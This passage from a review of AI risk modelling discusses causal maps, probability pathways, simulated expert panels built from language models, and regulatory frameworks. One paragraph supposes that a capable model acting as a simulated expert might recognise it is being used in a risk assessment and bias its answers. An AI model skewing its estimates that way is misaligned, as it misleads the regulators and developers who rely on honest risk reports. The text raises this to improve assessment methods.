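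To find scenarios, assessors go through a catalogue of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace pathways forward from the system and backward from possible harms. According to Murray and colleagues, the suggested way to estimate likelihood is to multiply three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that harm follows if they do. If these were 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the product would be 0.001, and the assessor would record the likelihood band containing that value. When team members disagree, they compare their reasoning and choose the highest reasonable estimate to avoid understating the risk.

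The method favours breadth over detail. Its designers prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This suits a first survey of a new system. A spreadsheet tool then combines the results into a report card. Bands are less useful for judging a safeguard, because a measure that halves a risk may leave it in the same band. Murray and colleagues also warn that such a systematic search can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

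### Can benchmarks and simulated experts supply the numbers?

Benchmark scores measure capability, so they do not translate directly into the probabilities used in a risk model. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues attribute this to what benchmarks are designed for. Test designers want repeatable comparisons under controlled conditions, whereas a risk model has to reflect attackers and defenders who adapt to one another. Experts therefore judge what the scores imply for those probabilities, but the weaker the tests are, the more the final number depends on opinion.

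Murray and colleagues agree that nobody can convert scores directly into risk, and say this is why they need experts. They give the experts historical frequencies and past cases, and ask them to consider what else a model could probably do if it could solve a given task. Even so, experts can interpret the same score differently. Human experts were much more confident than the language models standing in for them that an AI that had mastered Cybench, a set of hacking competition puzzles, would be useful in real attacks. Murray and colleagues' reply is therefore more convincing for comparisons within a scenario, such as which step AI helps most, than for a total risk estimate that a regulator would compare with a fixed limit.

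The team used simulated experts because human experts are scarce. A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the relevant field. In the simulation, a language model receives one of five detailed professional profiles, such as a specialist who tests companies' defences by attacking them. It analyses the benchmark task, proposes a range, checks for over- and underconfidence, and gives an estimate. The team then averages the five estimates.

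Before relying on these answers, the researchers checked whether they made sense. The estimates rose with the difficulty of the benchmark tasks and changed in the expected direction when attackers or defenders were stronger. Replacing one benchmark with another that tested similar skills changed the estimated uplift by at most 3.6 percentage points. The simulated experts also agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of human experts, but often gave much lower estimates of how far AI would increase quantities. Their estimates of total risk were also lower, and they expressed less uncertainty, especially about very capable AI. If the human experts are right, replacing them with language models would lead to underestimates of the risk from AI.

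Jackson and colleagues raise a circularity problem, since the tool that estimates the risk is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A more capable model might recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and bias its answers. Even without deliberate bias, five profiles of one language model share the same training, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people. This may be one reason the simulated experts seemed so sure.

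The workshop paper recommends combining language models with human oversight and the same structured procedures used for people, rather than excluding them, because there are few alternatives. The cyber study partly does this by having a specialist review the simulated estimates. But a reviewer looking for implausible values might miss a modest bias across all the estimates, and the consistency checks cannot show that the estimates are accurate.

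### Who uses risk pathways?

Regulators have begun to ask for risk models without saying how to build them. The EU's code of practice calls on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to carry out risk modelling (Measure 3.3) and risk estimation. According to Jackson and colleagues, the code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and experts disagree on what they are. A signatory could therefore choose a causal map, a fault tree or a Bayesian network, and would have to defend the choice. In the United States, California's SB 53 requires leading developers to set thresholds for catastrophic risk, which covers events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and to publish their risk assessments.

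Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build such risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance before allowing an AI model's release. Other high-risk industries have similar arrangements, but for AI this remains a proposal.

Companies' published safety frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds instead. Jackson and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds in these frameworks as of January 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon all named capabilities that would call for extra safeguards, such as automating attacks on well-defended targets. Such a threshold implies a pathway to harm but omits most of the steps.

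Meta's framework came closer to a risk pathway. It started from outcomes and linked each to a threat scenario and the capabilities that scenario would require. One outcome was widespread economic damage from fraud. In its scenario, an AI could run long-lasting scams from start to finish for much less than criminals currently pay for such services, which would require long-term planning and the use of web tools. A reader can follow this chain from capability to harm and question each link. However, it is a written threat scenario, not a causal map as the 2023 review uses the term, and it does not show how one scenario might affect another or how victims and banks might respond.

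Some frameworks included numbers, but few of them measured risk. Magic, a smaller developer, set one threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. An early version of OpenAI's framework used a doubling of attackers' productivity, but the company later removed it, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why. xAI defined catastrophic misuse as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The thresholds generally lacked probabilities, and many depended on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". Most frameworks also measured added risk against existing AI models instead of a world without AI. In the fraud example, the $2 million loss would become the new baseline, so the next model would seem to add little risk even though losses had already quadrupled.

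None of the thresholds in that comparison is expressed as a causal map. But the comparison covers only what companies published about cyber risk, so they may have drawn such maps for other risks or for internal use. Koessler and Schuett assumed that companies probably do draw them internally, on whiteboards.

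## How far can a causal map of AI risk be trusted?

A causal map that omits a pathway misleads people whether it is a whiteboard sketch or a model with full probabilities. The fullest recent discussion of such errors is Jackson and colleagues' September 2026 report on a workshop with 22 experts. Developers of both methods it compares, the six-step method and the threshold network, helped write it. So did Anna Katariina Wisakanto, whose method of broad bands the report calls "robust and defensible". The report is most credible on weaknesses, because there several of its authors are describing problems with their own work.

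### Do the arrows match the world?

Experienced facilitators accept that an arrow in a causal map represents only a belief. In *Knowledge Acquisition Using Group Support Systems*, Pyrko, Eden and Howick (2019) mapped city risks with experts from seven European cities and treated the knowledge they gathered as subjective.

The most direct way to test a map is to compare it with later events. Cremer and Whittlestone think that using their method and tracking its predictions is the only way to learn how accurate it is. But a causal arrow is harder to check than a forecast. On their map, representations that separate the features of an input lead to grammar and mathematical reasoning. Language models have since become good at both, but this doesn't confirm the arrow, because they may have acquired these skills in another way. Confirming it would require showing that the representations came first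 and that the skills depended on them.

Experiments can more easily test whether people decide better after drawing a map. Hodgkinson, Bown and colleagues (1999), in *Breaking the frame*, gave management students a business decision described either positively or negatively. The wording swayed students who chose first and mapped afterwards, but not those who drew a causal map before choosing. A second experiment had the same result with senior managers, who faced a dilemma much like a real one in their organisation.

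Wright and Goodwin (2002), in *Eliminating a framing bias by using simple instructions to 'think harder'*, found that telling students to think harder removed their framing bias as well as causal mapping did, and that experienced respondents did not show the bias at all. The benefit of mapping may therefore come from the time spent thinking rather than from drawing the arrows. Hodgkinson, Maule and colleagues (2002) defended the original findings in *Further reflections on the elimination of framing bias in strategic decision making*.

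A later experiment, reported in *Potential benefits of model use in group model building* (McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues, 2018), found no benefit from causal loop diagrams, which are causal maps that emphasise feedback. Participants played a manager at a magazine. Some built a diagram, some received a finished one, some received one along with all the relevant information, and a control group had only the minutes of a meeting. Using a diagram did not change how much importance people attached to critical information, how well they understood the feedback, or how confident they felt. *Potential benefits of using a causal loop diagram in group model building*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the participants were 93 business students who worked alone and only imagined being in a group. The result is therefore weak evidence about workshops in which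 people question one another's arrows.

We lack evidence on whether causal mapping improves real decisions. *How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models?* (O'Neill, Keith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of people who built or used models of feedback. Only eight measured decision quality, all in laboratories. People built a model in 16 of the 32 studies, but only one of those 16 measured decision quality. Groups that build models often report better communication and more agreement, but agreement can also come from conformity or compromise.

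Many people who use a causal map will not have helped to draw it. *How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which a causal diagram helped some readers and hindered others. On a question about avoiding weight gain, a familiar subject, 88.8% of people answered correctly without a diagram and 80.1% with one. On a question about managing diabetes, a diagram raised the share of correct answers from 69.9% to 86.6% among people who did not have the disease. These were everyday choices with one right answer, so the result may not carry over to AI. If it does, a map could help a minister who is new to the subject more than a specialist.

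The best defence of mapping is that a map can be useful before anyone knows whether it is accurate. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn write in *Seven methods for mapping systems* that drawing a map forces people to be specific about their assumptions, which others can then challenge. The usual alternative to mapping may also be worse. *Accounting for Systemic Risk in Analysis of Crisis Scenarios* (Gonzalez, Abbas and Paulsen, 2024) reviewed national risk assessments in OECD countries and found that none accounted for systemic risk, meaning risk that spreads through connections within and between sectors. The paper demonstrates group causal mapping as a remedy, using a scenario in which a cyberattack on communications networks endangers lives.

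### Pathways that nobody draws

Readers of a diagram tend to overlook what it omits. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), a reprint of a 1978 paper, showed this with a tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full tree had seven main branches, including the battery, the ignition and "all other problems". One group of experienced mechanics used the full tree to estimate how many of 100 imagined cases of a car not starting belonged to each branch. Another group did the same with three of the branches removed.

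The second group should have moved all the cases from the missing branches to "all other problems". For example, if the first group put 30 cases in those three branches and 10 in "all other problems", the second group should have put 40 in "all other problems". In the experiment, the mechanics raised that category by only about half as much as they should have, which would give 25 in this example. College students were also insensitive to the omissions. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

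Fischhoff and his co-authors also found that people considered a problem more important when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. A mapping group could likewise overrate an event by splitting it into several. The choice of central events can also depend on the method. O'Neill and colleagues cite research in which different measures of the same maps gave inconsistent results.

AI could cause harm through so many pathways that every risk model covers only some of them. The cyber study that applied the six-step method modelled nine scenarios, although the method's categories allow 560 combinations. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that many current methods may give only a lower bound on total risk. A lower bound is still useful for comparing safeguards or finding the largest known pathways. If the risk from known pathways alone exceeds a safety limit, a regulator has reason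 to act, but a total below the limit does not show that the system is safe. The total is a lower bound only if the estimates for the known pathways are not too high.

A systematic search, such as Wisakanto and colleagues' catalogue of capabilities and parts of society, can reduce omissions, but there is no agreed test for when a set of scenarios is complete enough. Adding a box for "other pathways" helps less than it seems to. The mechanics had such a box and underestimated how much belonged in it.

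### Steps that succeed together

Suppose an attack has two steps, each with a 10% chance of success. If the steps are independent, both succeed 1% of the time. If they are fully linked, so that one succeeds whenever the other does, both succeed 10% of the time. With three such steps, the chance that all succeed ranges from 0.1% to 10%, so the possible error grows with the length of the pathway.

The steps in a pathway are likely to be linked because one AI capability can help with several of them. Jackson and colleagues give the example that a model good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. They report that most current risk models nevertheless assume the steps are independent.

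One remedy is to add the shared cause to the diagram. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that attackers have a highly capable model, and neither step can succeed without it. If they have the model, each step has a 0.5 chance of success, regardless of whether the other succeeds. Each step then has a 0.1 chance overall (0.2 × 0.5), but the chance that both succeed is 0.05 (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5), five times the 0.01 (0.1 × 0.1) found by ignoring the shared cause. A causal map can show this cause with two arrows, but it needs numbers to show the size of the effect.

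Another remedy, used by Murray and colleagues, is to estimate each step's chance given that the earlier steps succeeded. In this example, the second step's chance would be 0.5 instead of 0.1. This works only if the experts keep that condition in mind.

Neither remedy is practical for every possible link. A map with *n* parameters has *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Estimating the strength of each link adds new uncertain numbers, which can defeat the purpose. Jackson and colleagues treat this as a strong reason to keep the number of parameters small.

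### Attackers and defenders who adapt

Most risk models describe one attack against fixed defences. But defenders may respond within hours, attackers change tactics, and both sides' methods shift from month to month. A causal map can show this as a loop, as the fraud map does with bank checks, but a standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops.

Analysts can get around this by giving the network a copy of each factor for each period. Fraud losses in January then lead to bank checks in February, which reduce successful calls in March. The copies require many more probabilities. In the fraud map, successful calls have three causes. If each cause is either high or low, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and each needs its own probability. Twelve monthly copies need 96 probabilities for this one factor. An analyst could use the same eight every month, but only by assuming that criminals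 and banks respond the same way all year.

A causal map avoids this problem because it contains less information. It shows that a feedback loop exists but not how fast or strong it is, which people judge poorly by eye. O'Neill and colleagues cite decades of experiments in which people misjudged feedback and ignored delays. Simple loops may still help readers. *Quantifying the Utility of Causal Models for Decision-Making* (Korshakova, Marsh and Kleinberg) reports experiments with 797 people in which 74% of answers were correct when a diagram included a feedback loop and 69% when it did not. Each loop had only two factors, so the result may not apply to a map with many factors.

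The workshop report also suggests simulating individual attackers and defenders, or keeping a simple model and updating it often. Participants favoured updating in response to events over following a fixed calendar. A much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack or the failure of a key assumption would each call for a review. To notice such a failure, the modellers would need to record every assumption and the evidence for it. Participants doubted that the field has enough people and money to keep up.

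### Testing without a catastrophe

A model of AI catastrophe is hard to test because its purpose is to help prevent the event that would test it. Insurers, by contrast, can check a flood model against records of past floods. Even for cyberattacks, where records exist, sources disagree about the damage, and databases of software weaknesses usually don't record whether attackers used AI.

Sensitivity analysis is a partial substitute. The analyst changes one input at a time and sees how much the result moves. In the linear version of the fraud map, halving the weight from voice-cloning quality to successful calls cuts victims' losses from 0.47 to 0.23. Halving the weight from the number of fraud groups to successful calls cuts them only to 0.44, so better evidence on the first arrow would be more useful. Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance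 when different experts supply the numbers. If they do, the model is at least consistent, but it can still be wrong, and changing the weights will not reveal a missing arrow.

Partial validation tests one part of a risk model against observed results. Some developers and evaluators already run trials that measure how much better novice hackers do at a challenge when they have unrestricted access to an AI model. Analysts could compare the result with the risk model's estimate for that step before using the result to update the estimate. For the fraud map, a trial could measure how often volunteers believe a cloned voice, but not whether higher profits would attract new criminals. These trials will become more important as attackers adopt AI for ordinary work, because it will be harder to find recent attacks that didn't involve AI to use as a baseline.

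### How much detail?

The workshop participants broadly agreed that, for many questions, a risk model should trace the causal steps from hazard to harm, but they disagreed about how finely to divide those steps. A detailed model can show how steps depend on one another and give more precise estimates. It also needs more data, and where data are scarce, the extra detail may create a false sense of accuracy and make the result depend heavily on weak assumptions. Many participants had doubts about the detail, and some of them preferred to combine several rough sources of evidence into an estimate accurate to within about a factor of ten.

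Small diagrams also did better in experiments with readers. When Korshakova and colleagues showed 598 people diagrams of different sizes, 76% of answers were correct with two factors and 70% with eleven. The larger diagrams contained everything in the smaller ones, so the extra information made decisions slightly worse. Earlier work they cite found that people did no better with complex diagrams than with none, but that simple diagrams designed for a particular decision did help.

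The mechanics' experiment is a reason for caution about this advice, because a smaller diagram omits more and its readers may not notice. A sensible compromise is to build and check a large map, then give decision-makers a small extract relevant to their choice, with a list of what it omits.

### Several models instead of one

Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus that the field needs several risk models. Some of them helped build one, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but they also give two independent reasons for it. The first is that different questions need different models. A regulator enforcing a limit needs a clear and cautious estimate of whether AI has crossed it, while a company choosing safeguards needs to know how each one interrupts a pathway to harm. The second is that comparing models shows which conclusions depend on a particular assumption.

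They argue that agreement on rankings may matter more than agreement on exact figures. Suppose two models estimate how much three safeguards would reduce yearly losses:

| Safeguard | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank checks | $40 million | $400 million |
| Caller verification | $20 million | $150 million |
| Public warnings | $5 million | $90 million |

Some of the invented figures differ between the two models by a factor of ten or more, but both models rank bank checks first. If all three safeguards cost the same, a company that can afford only one can choose bank checks. If bank checks cost $100 million a year, the company needs more than the ranking, because they are worth the money in one model but not in the other. A ranking also can't show whether total risk exceeds a legal limit.

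Jackson and colleagues compare the approach to climate science and epidemiology, where researchers average the forecasts of several models and give more weight to those with greater predictive skill. Weather forecasters can measure that skill every day, but researchers have no outcomes for AI catastrophes with which to set the weights. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when they share experts, benchmarks or assumptions, since they may all contain the same error.

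### When a map causes harm

Cremer and Whittlestone warn that a causal map that identifies the wrong warning signs could draw attention to the wrong area of AI, waste resources and distract from more important problems. They still prefer an imperfect map to none, because they expect individual researchers' separate guesses to be wrong more often. They also suggest setting a low bar for what counts as a warning sign, since monitoring a few harmless developments is better than missing an important one.

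An accurate map has dangers too. A detailed pathway to harm could help an attacker, so participants in the 2026 workshop suggested sharing general findings widely and sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies. Cremer and Whittlestone worry that a map of which advances make others possible could also serve as a research plan, so publishing it could speed up the progress it was meant to give warning of. They accept this risk because they think the public will gain more from the chance to debate AI's effects in advance. That debate requires time between the warning sign and the advances that follow, and they acknowledge that in some cases there could be very little.
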